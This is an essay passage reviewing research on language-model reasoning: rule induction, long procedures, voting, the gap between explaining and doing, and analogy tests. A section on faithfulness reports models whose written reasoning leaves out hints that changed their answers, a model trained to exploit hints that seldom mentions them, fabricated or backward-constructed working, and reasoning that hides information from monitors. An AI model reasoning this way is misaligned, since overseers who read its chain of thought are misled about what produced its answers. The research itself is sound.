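The reasoning itself was also a problem. On two datasets, Zheng and colleagues tested separately whether models could state the rule and whether they could apply it once told. Stating it was harder. On one of the datasets, MiniSCAN, models both found and applied the rule in only 5% of cases, yet 17% of their answers after a chain of thought were correct, so in many cases the model wrote down a wrong rule and still gave the right answer. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the answer draws on both the written reasoning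 and an implicit recognition of the pattern that the model could have used without writing.

A model that states a rule is forming a hypothesis about the examples, so this is a small case of explanatory reasoning, and here models did better by recognising the pattern than by describing it. This may no longer hold for the strongest models. The reasoning models that Zheng and colleagues tested wrote 40 times as much as ordinary models that answered directly and did no better, but later reasoning models have become far better at grid puzzles of this kind.

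### How long procedures go wrong

A chain of thought can store a running balance only if the model keeps writing it down. *RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues, found that models often stop doing so. It asked models to decide whether a string obeys a set of grammar rules, with up to 500 rules and strings of up to 50 symbols.

In a tiny example, a sentence is an A followed by a B, A is "t43 t51", and B is "t66 t72". The string "t43 t51 t66 t72" follows these rules, and swapping its first two symbols breaks them. With more rules, a string can be divided in many ways. The number of steps in the standard method grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string five times as long needs 125 times as many steps.

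The models' working grew much more slowly than that. Its length peaked at around a tenth of the permitted maximum, then fell as the strings got longer, so the models had not run out of room. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, at 70.4% where guessing gives 50%, and all eight models were close to guessing on the largest grammars.

Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the written answers of three GPT-4.1 models into derivations and guesses. On short strings the models often tried to derive the string from the rules, but on longer ones they increasingly argued from features such as length. One model correctly rejected a string, but its stated reason was that the string lacked a symbol that did not appear anywhere in the grammar.

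OpenAI hides o3's reasoning, so the researchers could only infer the same change in that model from the amount of text. The tests took place in April and May 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But they show that models did not always use a procedure on a larger problem, even when they had enough room for it and could carry it out on a small one.

Models also fail when the prompt spells out every step. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models two numbers and a list of instructions such as "S₃ = S₁ + S₂" and "S₄ = S₃ − S₂". On average, the models got the final value right 63% of the time when there were 5 steps and 20% when there were 95.

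The error formula fits these averages badly. A success rate of 63% over 5 steps implies an error rate of about 9% per step, which would leave roughly 0.015% after 95 steps, not the observed 20%. The likely reason is that the averages combine models that were usually right with models that almost never were, and easy instructions with hard ones. Models were 35 percentage points more accurate on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where repeated multiplication produced numbers with more than 190 digits.

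When every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell less, from 59.6% to 33.6%, so some of the decline comes from difficult arithmetic. This smaller drop is better evidence of trouble following steps.

Panda and colleagues also checked the intermediate values for the ten models that usually wrote them down. In the 95-step problems, these models completed an average of about 27 steps (28%) before their first mistake. Arithmetic slips were the most common first mistake, but the share that were skipped steps or wrong operands (such as using S₄ instead of S₅) rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as the lists grew. Accuracy was 24 points lower when a step could refer to values from up to seven steps back than when it used only the latest ones. In the longest problems, 43% of the final answers counted as wrong were missing or unreadable.

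A simpler task shows what a single written step consists of. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) returned to the shift cipher from McCoy and colleagues' experiment and had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. The models did not do equally well with every shift and every word, as they would have if they had followed the procedure exactly. Three separate influences affected their performance.

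| Influence | What the researchers saw |
| --- | --- |
| Probability | GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the decoded word was. Words such as "mariner" were easier than "xcbrouw". |
| Memory | Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which is by far the most common on the web. |
| Noisy steps | Accuracy fell as the shift grew, then rose again towards 25, since moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. |

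Across all shifts, GPT-4 averaged 32% accuracy with written steps and close to zero without them. If errors on each letter were independent, 32% would mean about 85% accuracy per letter, because 0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32. So the model got most steps right, but not consistently enough to get most seven-letter words right.

When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 became almost perfect at formally the same task. It could therefore carry out the procedure, and its errors with letters depended on the symbols used. The influence of likely words probably comes from the last step, where the model puts the letters together. If it has decoded "marinar", a bias toward real words will correct the mistake, but the same bias can introduce an error into a correct "xcbrouw". The three models studied are old, and the percentages will not carry over to newer ones. But the study does show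 that those models were not relying on memory alone, since they succeeded on unfamiliar shifts, or following the rule exactly, since accuracy jumped at a shift of 13.

### Splitting a task into voted steps

If long chains fail because small errors accumulate, it should help to catch each error before the next step uses it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and failed with more, though people dispute what those results mean.

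Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, for every single move. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the vote picks the right one with probability

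1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

Raising k by 1 makes a wrong result about 1,000 times rarer when p is 99.9%. The table gives the resulting chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

| Error rate of one call | k = 1 (no vote) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 0 | 35% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

With a required lead of k = 3 votes, the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer puzzles would not need many more votes per move. But the method needs an extremely large number of calls if each call handles many moves, because two long answers rarely agree in every detail.

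Voting works only if different calls make different mistakes. If the model gives the same wrong move most of the time, more votes will confirm it. In a trial run on 10,000 moves, two sets of answers had no errors in common, but in the full run some moves had more shared errors than chance would explain, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

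The result is strong evidence against the claim that unreliable steps make long tasks impossible, but it does not show a model following a million-step procedure by itself. People chose the strategy and divided up the task, and an ordinary program passed the position from one call to the next, counted the votes and decided when to move on. The language model only had to apply a rule to the position it was given. A diagnosis or a detective story does not come divided into steps like this, so someone would first have to work out the steps.

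### Writing a program

When the procedure is known, a model can write a program and let a computer execute it. This one, in the programming language Python, checks brackets of a single kind:

```
balance = 0
balanced = True
for symbol in string:
    balance += 1 if symbol == "(" else -1
    if balance < 0:
        balanced = False
print(balanced and balance == 0)
```

The model writes the same seven-line program whether the string has eleven brackets or eleven million, so n in the formula (1 − e)ⁿ is now the length of the program rather than the string. This advantage is lost if the model has to retype the string into the program, because it can lose its place as easily when copying a thousand brackets as when counting them. The program should therefore read the original text directly.

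Sprague and colleagues measured the benefit by separating planning a solution from executing it. In one problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is a short Python program that divides 48 by 1.2. The model could then state the result immediately, work through the program in writing, or pass it to a Python interpreter, which gives 40.

Most of the improvement over direct answers came from working through the plan in writing rather than from having one. Letting an interpreter carry out the plan worked best in most cases. The same was true of logic problems, with a theorem prover instead of an interpreter. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such tools.

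Guo and colleagues found a larger gap on their swapping puzzles. Twelve models solved between 17% and 42% of the puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps when they used a chain of thought, and between 76% and 94% when they could use a program that finds the solution. The program was ready-made and exact, so the comparison shows the most a tool could add, not how models perform when they have to write their own. The remaining failures came from badly formatted requests and mistakes in copying the puzzle or its solution, and weaker models made more of them.

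A program can also use only the facts it is given. In the department store mystery, a few lines of code comparing the times would have ruled out Ed, whom GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly named. But such code could not establish that George was not in the fitting room while he was ordering trousers at the till. The model would have to infer that from the story before the program could use it.

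## Does a correct account of a procedure show that the model can follow it?

A model that writes the bracket program has stated the procedure exactly, but it may be unable to carry out that procedure itself or to report truthfully how it reached an answer. People can also have one of these abilities without the others. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished "knowing that" from "knowing how" in 1949, and *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a tennis player, who can learn the right technique for a serve from a description but needs practice to hit one.

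We treat a good explanation as a sign of competence. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that this is a sensible shortcut, since asking someone to explain a principle takes much less work than checking their past performance. But the shortcut depends on those who can explain a procedure usually being able to follow it, which may not be true of a system that learned to do both from text.

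### Comparing 9.9 with 9.11

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 called 9.11 larger than 9.9, even though it wrote in its explanation that 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place. It also gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. But when asked how to compare decimals in general, it gave the correct method (line up the decimal points and compare digits from the left) and correctly compared the same two numbers as an example. GPT-4o made the same mistake and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

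Zhang claims that models develop separate internal pathways for describing a procedure and for executing it. Training treats "how to multiply" and "56 × 76 =" as two pieces of text to continue, so nothing makes the first guide the second. On this view the problem is structural, and neither larger models nor better prompts will remove it.

The main evidence comes from LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small Meta model from 2023. Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction, a sum in symbols and a sentence containing the result. The model's vectors for the instructions clustered well apart from those for the other two forms. But instructions use different words from sums, so a model would probably represent them differently even if it used the same circuits for both. Zhang did not alter the activations to test whether one pathway could work without the other. Finding a pattern in the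 activations doesn't show what it does, which is also true of the depth signal in Sharma and colleagues' bracket models.

Zhang also argues that a transformer cannot multiply exactly in one pass, but the argument relies on the false claim that multiplication lies outside TC⁰. Shallow circuits of threshold gates can multiply whole numbers. The small networks Zhang analyses cannot compute every product exactly, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition shows that rough quantities can still produce an exact answer.

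The decimal error may have simpler causes. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to tokenization, because the model often receives "9.11" as 9, a point and 11, and 11 is more than 9. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) investigates the hypothesis that a similar error in Llama-3.1-8B depends on the format of the prompt.

There is also evidence that stating a rule in the text can help a model follow it. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters compared 8.11 with 8.9. It rewrote 0.9 as 0.90, compared that with 0.11 and got the right answer. *SemVerBench* (2026) tested how models read software version requirements. Models often took ">1" to allow version 1.0.5, although in the notation used it means 2.0.0 or later. Putting the rule in the prompt corrected this error and two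 other recurring ones.

Model size also seems to matter. In *From Execution to Capability* (2026), written procedures raised a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new scientific problems from 3.3% to 13.3%, but helped a 9-billion-parameter model much less. So the failure Zhang describes is real, but the case for a permanent split between two pathways is weak.

### Potemkin understanding

GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognized that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

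The argument starts from why exams work for people. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, we can learn less about them from a good exam result.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined.

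| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the error rate only for the first figure, because guessing would be right half the time and they wanted 1 to stand for guessing. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complained that doubling inflates the numbers and halved all three, but the 40% figures had not been doubled.

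The post's better objections are that students memorise definitions without understanding them and that the study did not give people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues answer that they can show mistakes no person who understood the concept would make, but a few examples can't establish how often people fail. Many people who could define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one. Judging examples takes less skill than writing them, so the error rate for judging is the most informative of the three.

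In another test, models wrote an example or a counterexample and later judged their own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini did so 1.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was almost as consistent as o3-mini but no better than the ordinary models at using the concepts, so consistency and correctness evidently don't always improve together.

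### Newer models

In 2026 there was still a gap, at least in smaller models, between describing a procedure and following it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini in a simulated market where competing sellers choose their locations. The two models described a correct strategy about equally often, in 37 and 36 of 135 cases respectively, but GPT-4.1-mini carried one out in one case and GPT-5-mini in 20.

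*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) gave stronger models a harder test based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* added five tasks for each puzzle. The model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether other pairs followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input.

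GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. These three and two other models got all five extra tasks right on only 21 to 58% of puzzles. Part of this drop comes from requiring all five to be right, because a model that passes each of five independent tasks 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44).

The study's main evidence is that models contradicted rules they had written correctly as programs. When the program was right and another answer was wrong, the two agreed in only 21% of cases. But disagreement in these cases is almost guaranteed by definition, since a fully correct program must disagree with a wrong answer. Each task also ran in a new conversation, so the model could not see its program and had to infer the rule again.

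A smaller but more informative experiment used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tasks, and in 20.2% when given the same task five times. Most of the inconsistency therefore looks like ordinary unreliability, and only a small part seems specific to using the same rule in a different way.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) found similar unreliability within a single task. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of test grids right, but every model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of puzzles. If a model either had the rule and always applied it correctly, or didn't have it and got every grid wrong, it would get all ten right in about 63% of puzzles. If its chance of success on each grid were independent of the others, it would do so in about 1%.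 The result lies between these, so the models probably often had a rule that worked on only some grids, or had the right rule and misapplied it.

Models can also answer correctly while stating the wrong rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a human check of the rules that models gave with their answers to simpler puzzles. When OpenAI's o3 received the grids as text, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The figure for people was about 7%, although many of their rules were too unclear to classify. Some of the models' rules relied on the arbitrary numbers that stood for colours. When o3 received the grids as images, it stated the intended rule more often (40.0% of puzzles) than it produced the right grid (29.2%).

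### Claude's account of its own addition

A model can also do a task correctly but describe its method wrongly. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly without carrying, but when asked how, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own method for doing arithmetic within a forward pass, which no human text describes.

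So Claude described a correct method for addition but was wrong to say it had used that method. This needn't be a lie, because nothing in this example suggests that the model had an accurate description and withheld it.

The steps a model writes before its answer can also be false. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the square root of 64, which matched its written steps. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to it. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so the missing calculation is weaker evidence of false working than the backward reasoning, which the researchers could see.

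### When a hint changes the answer

Researchers can test for false reports without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the remark. This tests faithfulness, the degree to which a model's stated reasoning matches what produced its answer.

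Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they planted cues such as a supposed expert's suggested answer, or worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, and the written reasoning justified the new answers without mentioning the cues.

In the same year, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning itself. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models could still reach the correct answer when the reasoning stopped early or contained planted errors. Lanham's group also found that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied, a result that Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*

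Those models wrote out steps only when prompted to. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit such hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

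Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and the rates depended more on model family and training than on size. They also depended on how responses were classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. But the models differed by much more than that, so low faithfulness is not a fixed property of reasoning models.

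In a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, though final answers may also leave out the hint because they are summaries. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually miss it.

The type of hint can greatly affect whether a model acknowledges using it. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

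The problem also appears without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and make a different argument for each. Reasoning models were more faithful than others in this study, but not entirely faithful.

### Do people do any better?

People give false accounts of their own thinking too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. This closely resembles a model changing its answer because of a hint and not mentioning the hint.

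The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that models can't reason because they misreport how they reach their answers, since the same argument would show that the shoppers can't reason either. But it doesn't make a model's report more trustworthy. We also know roughly which human reports to doubt, whereas the results for models vary widely with their training and the type of hint.

A better defence of written reasoning is that some tasks can't be done without it. A model can follow a hint to answer C within a single forward pass, so its chain of thought can be about something else. But to track five cups correctly through a thousand swaps, the model probably needs to write down the intermediate positions. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* makes a similar argument. The hint experiments therefore test models where unfaithful reasoning is easiest,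 and the rates of unfaithful reasoning they find shouldn't be applied to long calculations.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may be misleading or hard to read. Young cites Roger and Greenblatt, who showed that a model's ordinary-looking reasoning can contain hidden information. A model can also give a wrong final answer after correct working. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model counted the r's in "strawberry" letter by letter and kept a correct running count, but as the written working grew longer, its final answer changed to 6 and then 8.

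### What a fluent explanation is evidence of

A correct explanation shows that the model can state the rule, which can then go into a prompt, guide written steps or become a program. It is also some evidence of wider ability, since a model that gets the rule wrong will probably misapply it. But it is poor evidence that a direct answer to a particular problem is right, and the addition example shows that it may be no evidence of how the model reached that answer.

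*Why We Care About Understanding* suggests checking understanding by asking for an explanation, changing the situation, or setting an especially hard case. The last two checks carry over to models better than the first, because a memorised definition is not enough to pass them.

To find out whether a model's working produced its answer, researchers have to intervene or examine the model's internal states. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning from those states as the model writes each token. When a model keeps a running balance of brackets, a simpler check is to change one written balance from 3 to 4 and let the model continue. If the later balances don't change, the model was not using the number it had written.

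## Does failure at counting show that a model cannot reason?

A model may fail a reasoning test because it cannot reason, or because it lacks some minor skill that the test happens to need. Language models count so badly that they may fail any test involving counting even if they can reason. The clearest example is a dispute about analogies.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy puzzles about as well as people. In one kind, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and separately Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, suspected that the model relied on similar puzzles in its training data. They tried the puzzles with a shuffled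 alphabet, and the GPT models did worse.

In Hodel and West's alphabet, the first six letters are x y l k w b, and the eleventh to sixteenth are j r q a h v. The prompt gives the model the whole alphabet and then the puzzle. If "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", then "j r q a" should change to "j r q h", because w comes right after k, and h right after a. In a harder version the last letter moves two places, so "x y l k" becomes "x y l b" and the answer is "j r q v".

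The critics took the drop as a sign that the models retrieve familiar patterns and cannot form abstract ones. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) suggested instead that the models had trouble with the precise counting needed to work out where letters stand in an unfamiliar list. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

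| Version of GPT-4 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 21.7% correct |
| Code available, but told not to use it | 22.5% correct |
| Chain of thought | Better than a direct answer, but clearly worse than people |
| Code available and allowed | No detectable difference from people |

Nobody told GPT-4 to count or mentioned that positions mattered. It wrote the programs itself and used them only to turn letters into positions, so it still had to find the rule. Of its wrong answers, 38% followed another rule that also made sense, compared with 39% of people's wrong answers in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment. In a separate test without code, GPT-4 correctly said how far apart two letters were only 10.8% of the time, even though they were never more than two places apart. A solver that can't work out those distances will fail the puzzles however good it is at analogies.

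The match with people is approximate. Webb and colleagues graded the code-running version by hand on 120 problems, and a score from so few problems can be off by about nine points either way.

One could also object to letting GPT-4 use code at all, because the model might still be retrieving a familiar solution. Once it has converted the letters to their positions, "x y l k" becomes 1 2 3 4 and "j r q a" becomes 11 12 13 14, and a puzzle about consecutive numbers is as familiar as one about the normal alphabet. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve strange problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 chose the conversion without help. Their reply seems right to me, because seeing that only the positions matter is most of the abstraction the critics wanted.

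Critics could more plausibly argue that the easiest puzzles hardly require counting, since to say what follows a, the model only has to find a in the printed alphabet and copy the next letter. GPT-4 may have failed some of these puzzles because the normal alphabet, in which b follows a, interfered, just as its cipher decoding drifted toward common words and common shifts. If so, trouble with counting explains only some of the failures, but this kind of interference isn't a lack of abstraction either.

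### Learning what "wudsy" means

Other tests of abstraction involve much less counting. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models a task that psychologists had already given to people. The learner sees a set of up to five objects, such as a small green circle and a large blue triangle, and guesses which are "wudsy". It then learns the right answers and moves on to the next set, for 25 sets in all.

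"Wudsy" had 112 possible meanings. Of these, 34 depend only on the object's own features, as in "a circle and not blue". The other 78 also depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". The table gives accuracy over the last quarter of the objects, when the learner has seen the most examples.

| Learner | Rules about the object alone | Rules about the whole set |
| --- | --- | --- |
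| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B, a small Google model | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 (14 sets only) | 70.3% | 70.9% |

The first column is much better evidence than the second. After 14 sets, people scored 90.0% on rules about the object alone and 75.3% on rules about the whole set. GPT-2, a very weak model, was far behind people on the first kind of rule but only four points behind on the second, so a learner can apparently do fairly well on rules about the whole set without learning them.

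GPT-4's own descriptions of its rules support this. For the simpler rules, its labels agreed with the rule it stated 96.3% of the time. But the final rule it stated was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of those cases, and in none of the 78 harder ones. When the true rule was "same color as another object", GPT-4 stated "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))", which fitted only 39% of the labels it had seen. It listed past examples and missed the relation between the objects. We can't say whether people would have stated better rules, because the original experimenters found their participants' descriptions too vague to use.

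Loo and colleagues then trained Gemma on people's answers, including their mistakes. On new lists of objects, it accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's responses, more than the best earlier model, which had built-in logical operators. A version trained on the correct answers was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6%, so the close match depended on training with human data. The match held for 20 rules that the researchers had left out of the training, but not for whether an object's shape had "the majority color", where training on the other rules barely changed the model's behaviour. That rule requires comparing counts, but it was also unlike anything in the training, so counting may not explain the failure.

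### People's logic also depends on content

The argument "All dogs are animals, and some animals are friendly, so some dogs are friendly" is invalid even though it sounds fine, as replacing "friendly" with "snakes" shows. Psychologists have found for decades that people tend to accept invalid arguments when they already believe the conclusion. People also reason differently about problems with the same logical form when the wording or setting changes.

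Loo and colleagues describe two interpretations. Some psychologists think that people ordinarily never fully separate form from content when they reason, at least without training or deliberate effort. Others think that people do have formal rules, but that beliefs, limited attention and how they interpret language interfere with them. Several studies have found similar errors in language models, which fits GPT-4's trouble with the sweet restaurant where everything was spicy.

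People can reason even though content sways their judgments, so being swayed by content doesn't show that a model cannot reason. Nor does making the same errors show that models reason as people do, because they may have learned the errors from text by people who made them. It would be better to compare how much a warning to ignore the content helps models and people.

### Do models only appear to explain?

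In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, from December 2025, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and three colleagues argue that language models only appear to perform abduction, even when their scores are human-like. Their best argument is that a good investigator both thinks of hypotheses and tests them, whereas a language model produces hypotheses without checking them against the world.

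In an example from Floridi and colleagues, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, then adds that "based on your description" the battery is more likely, although the user described nothing beyond the cold. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model ends with a verdict because people usually do. They also observe that models tend to offer an explanation when it would be more sensible to ask for more information. AbductionBench gives this some support, since models investigating cyberattacks hardly ever corrected a wrong first answer.

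Floridi and colleagues consider the objection that models sometimes outperform people, which seems odd for mere imitators. They answer that a student who has seen enough worked examples can solve a new problem in the same format, but will fail if the format changes slightly. They cite the analogy puzzles as a case where small changes caused failure. But the shuffled alphabet was such a change, and GPT-4 handled it once it could count, so this example is now some evidence against their view.

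Another objection is that abduction requires knowledge of causes, which models supposedly lack, so even the resemblance should be shallow. A model asked what could cause smoke will answer "fire" in a causal sense, because it has learned the relation from language, and those who raise the objection grant that this is often enough to mimic human causal reasoning. The model has no experience of fire. But most people who know that pre-eclampsia can disturb vision learned it from a book or a doctor, and we don't say that they only appear to use this knowledge when they suggest a diagnosis. Knowledge from text may be less reliable, but that is a different objection from saying that models lack causal knowledge.

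They also say that reasoning models still work by completing text, and that if a model needs a separate system to check its hypotheses, that "only proves the point". This is a fair description of a model without tools. But it makes the thesis hard to refute, because whenever a model tests a hypothesis successfully, one can credit the tool, even though scientists also need instruments such as thermometers.

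Paul Thagard reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. He tested ChatGPT on forming and evaluating explanatory hypotheses, and judged that it could do both in many areas. This view fits his earlier work, since he invented ECHO, a program that evaluates explanations without any experience of what they describe. But ChatGPT may have recalled good answers to familiar questions rather than inferred them. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is more convincing because it altered the model's internal features instead of relying on how its answers sounded. Suppressing the features for pre-eclampsia changed which symptom the model asked about, so in at least that textbook case, a hypothesis influenced its question.

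### Extrapolating from the training data

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, take a position in between. They give a model the text "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", and it answers 12. On the web, "8 + 3 =" is nearly always followed by 11, so the model can't simply be repeating the usual continuation. It has picked up from the examples that it should add one to the sum. They call this context-directed extrapolation, meaning that the prompt directs the model to relevant parts of what it learned in training, and the model extrapolates from them.

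Given the two examples, 12 is the most likely continuation, but to predict it, the model has to work out the rule in some way. We therefore learn little from being told that a model predicts likely text.

The best evidence for a limit comes from replacing the familiar words in a problem without changing its logic. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4 had to plan how to restack coloured blocks. It solved 35.6% of the problems, compared with 78% for people. When the testers consistently replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words, its success rate fell to 0%, or 2% with one worked example. A planner that used only the logical structure would have done equally well on both versions. People would probably also do worse with the strange words, but a drop this large suggests that GPT-4 relied heavily on the familiar ones.

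They also cite tests of arithmetic in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 15 is 43 (7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over). The models did worse than in ordinary arithmetic but better than chance, as one would expect if they could partly adapt a familiar method.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues conclude that models can explain and classify what they have learned but cannot apply it to something truly new. They add that a success counts against this view only if neither memory nor extrapolation from the prompt could explain it. This requirement is sensible, but almost no test can meet it while training data remain secret. Without some measure of how much a problem differs from the training data, their account is compatible with most successes as well as most failures.

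### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers chose puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, to try to get around memorised answers. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds failed completely on large puzzles, at around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi.

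Two further findings made the study famous. As the puzzles approached the size at which models failed, the models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. And when the prompt contained the full algorithm, so that the models only had to carry it out, they still failed at about the same size.

Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called the study "pretty devastating". He thought it confirmed his argument, which he had made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but break down outside it. He wrote that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the Tower of Hanoi, and that a computer solved it in 1957.

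The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), blamed the models' failures on the design of the experiments. The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each added disk, so a full list soon exceeds what a model can write. Lawsen also quoted a model that broke off its list "to avoid making this too long".

The token limit is unlikely to explain the failures at eight disks. The shortest solution takes 255 moves, which is about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, and Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000.

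| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens for the moves | Typical first mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 255 | About 2,600 | Around move 40 |
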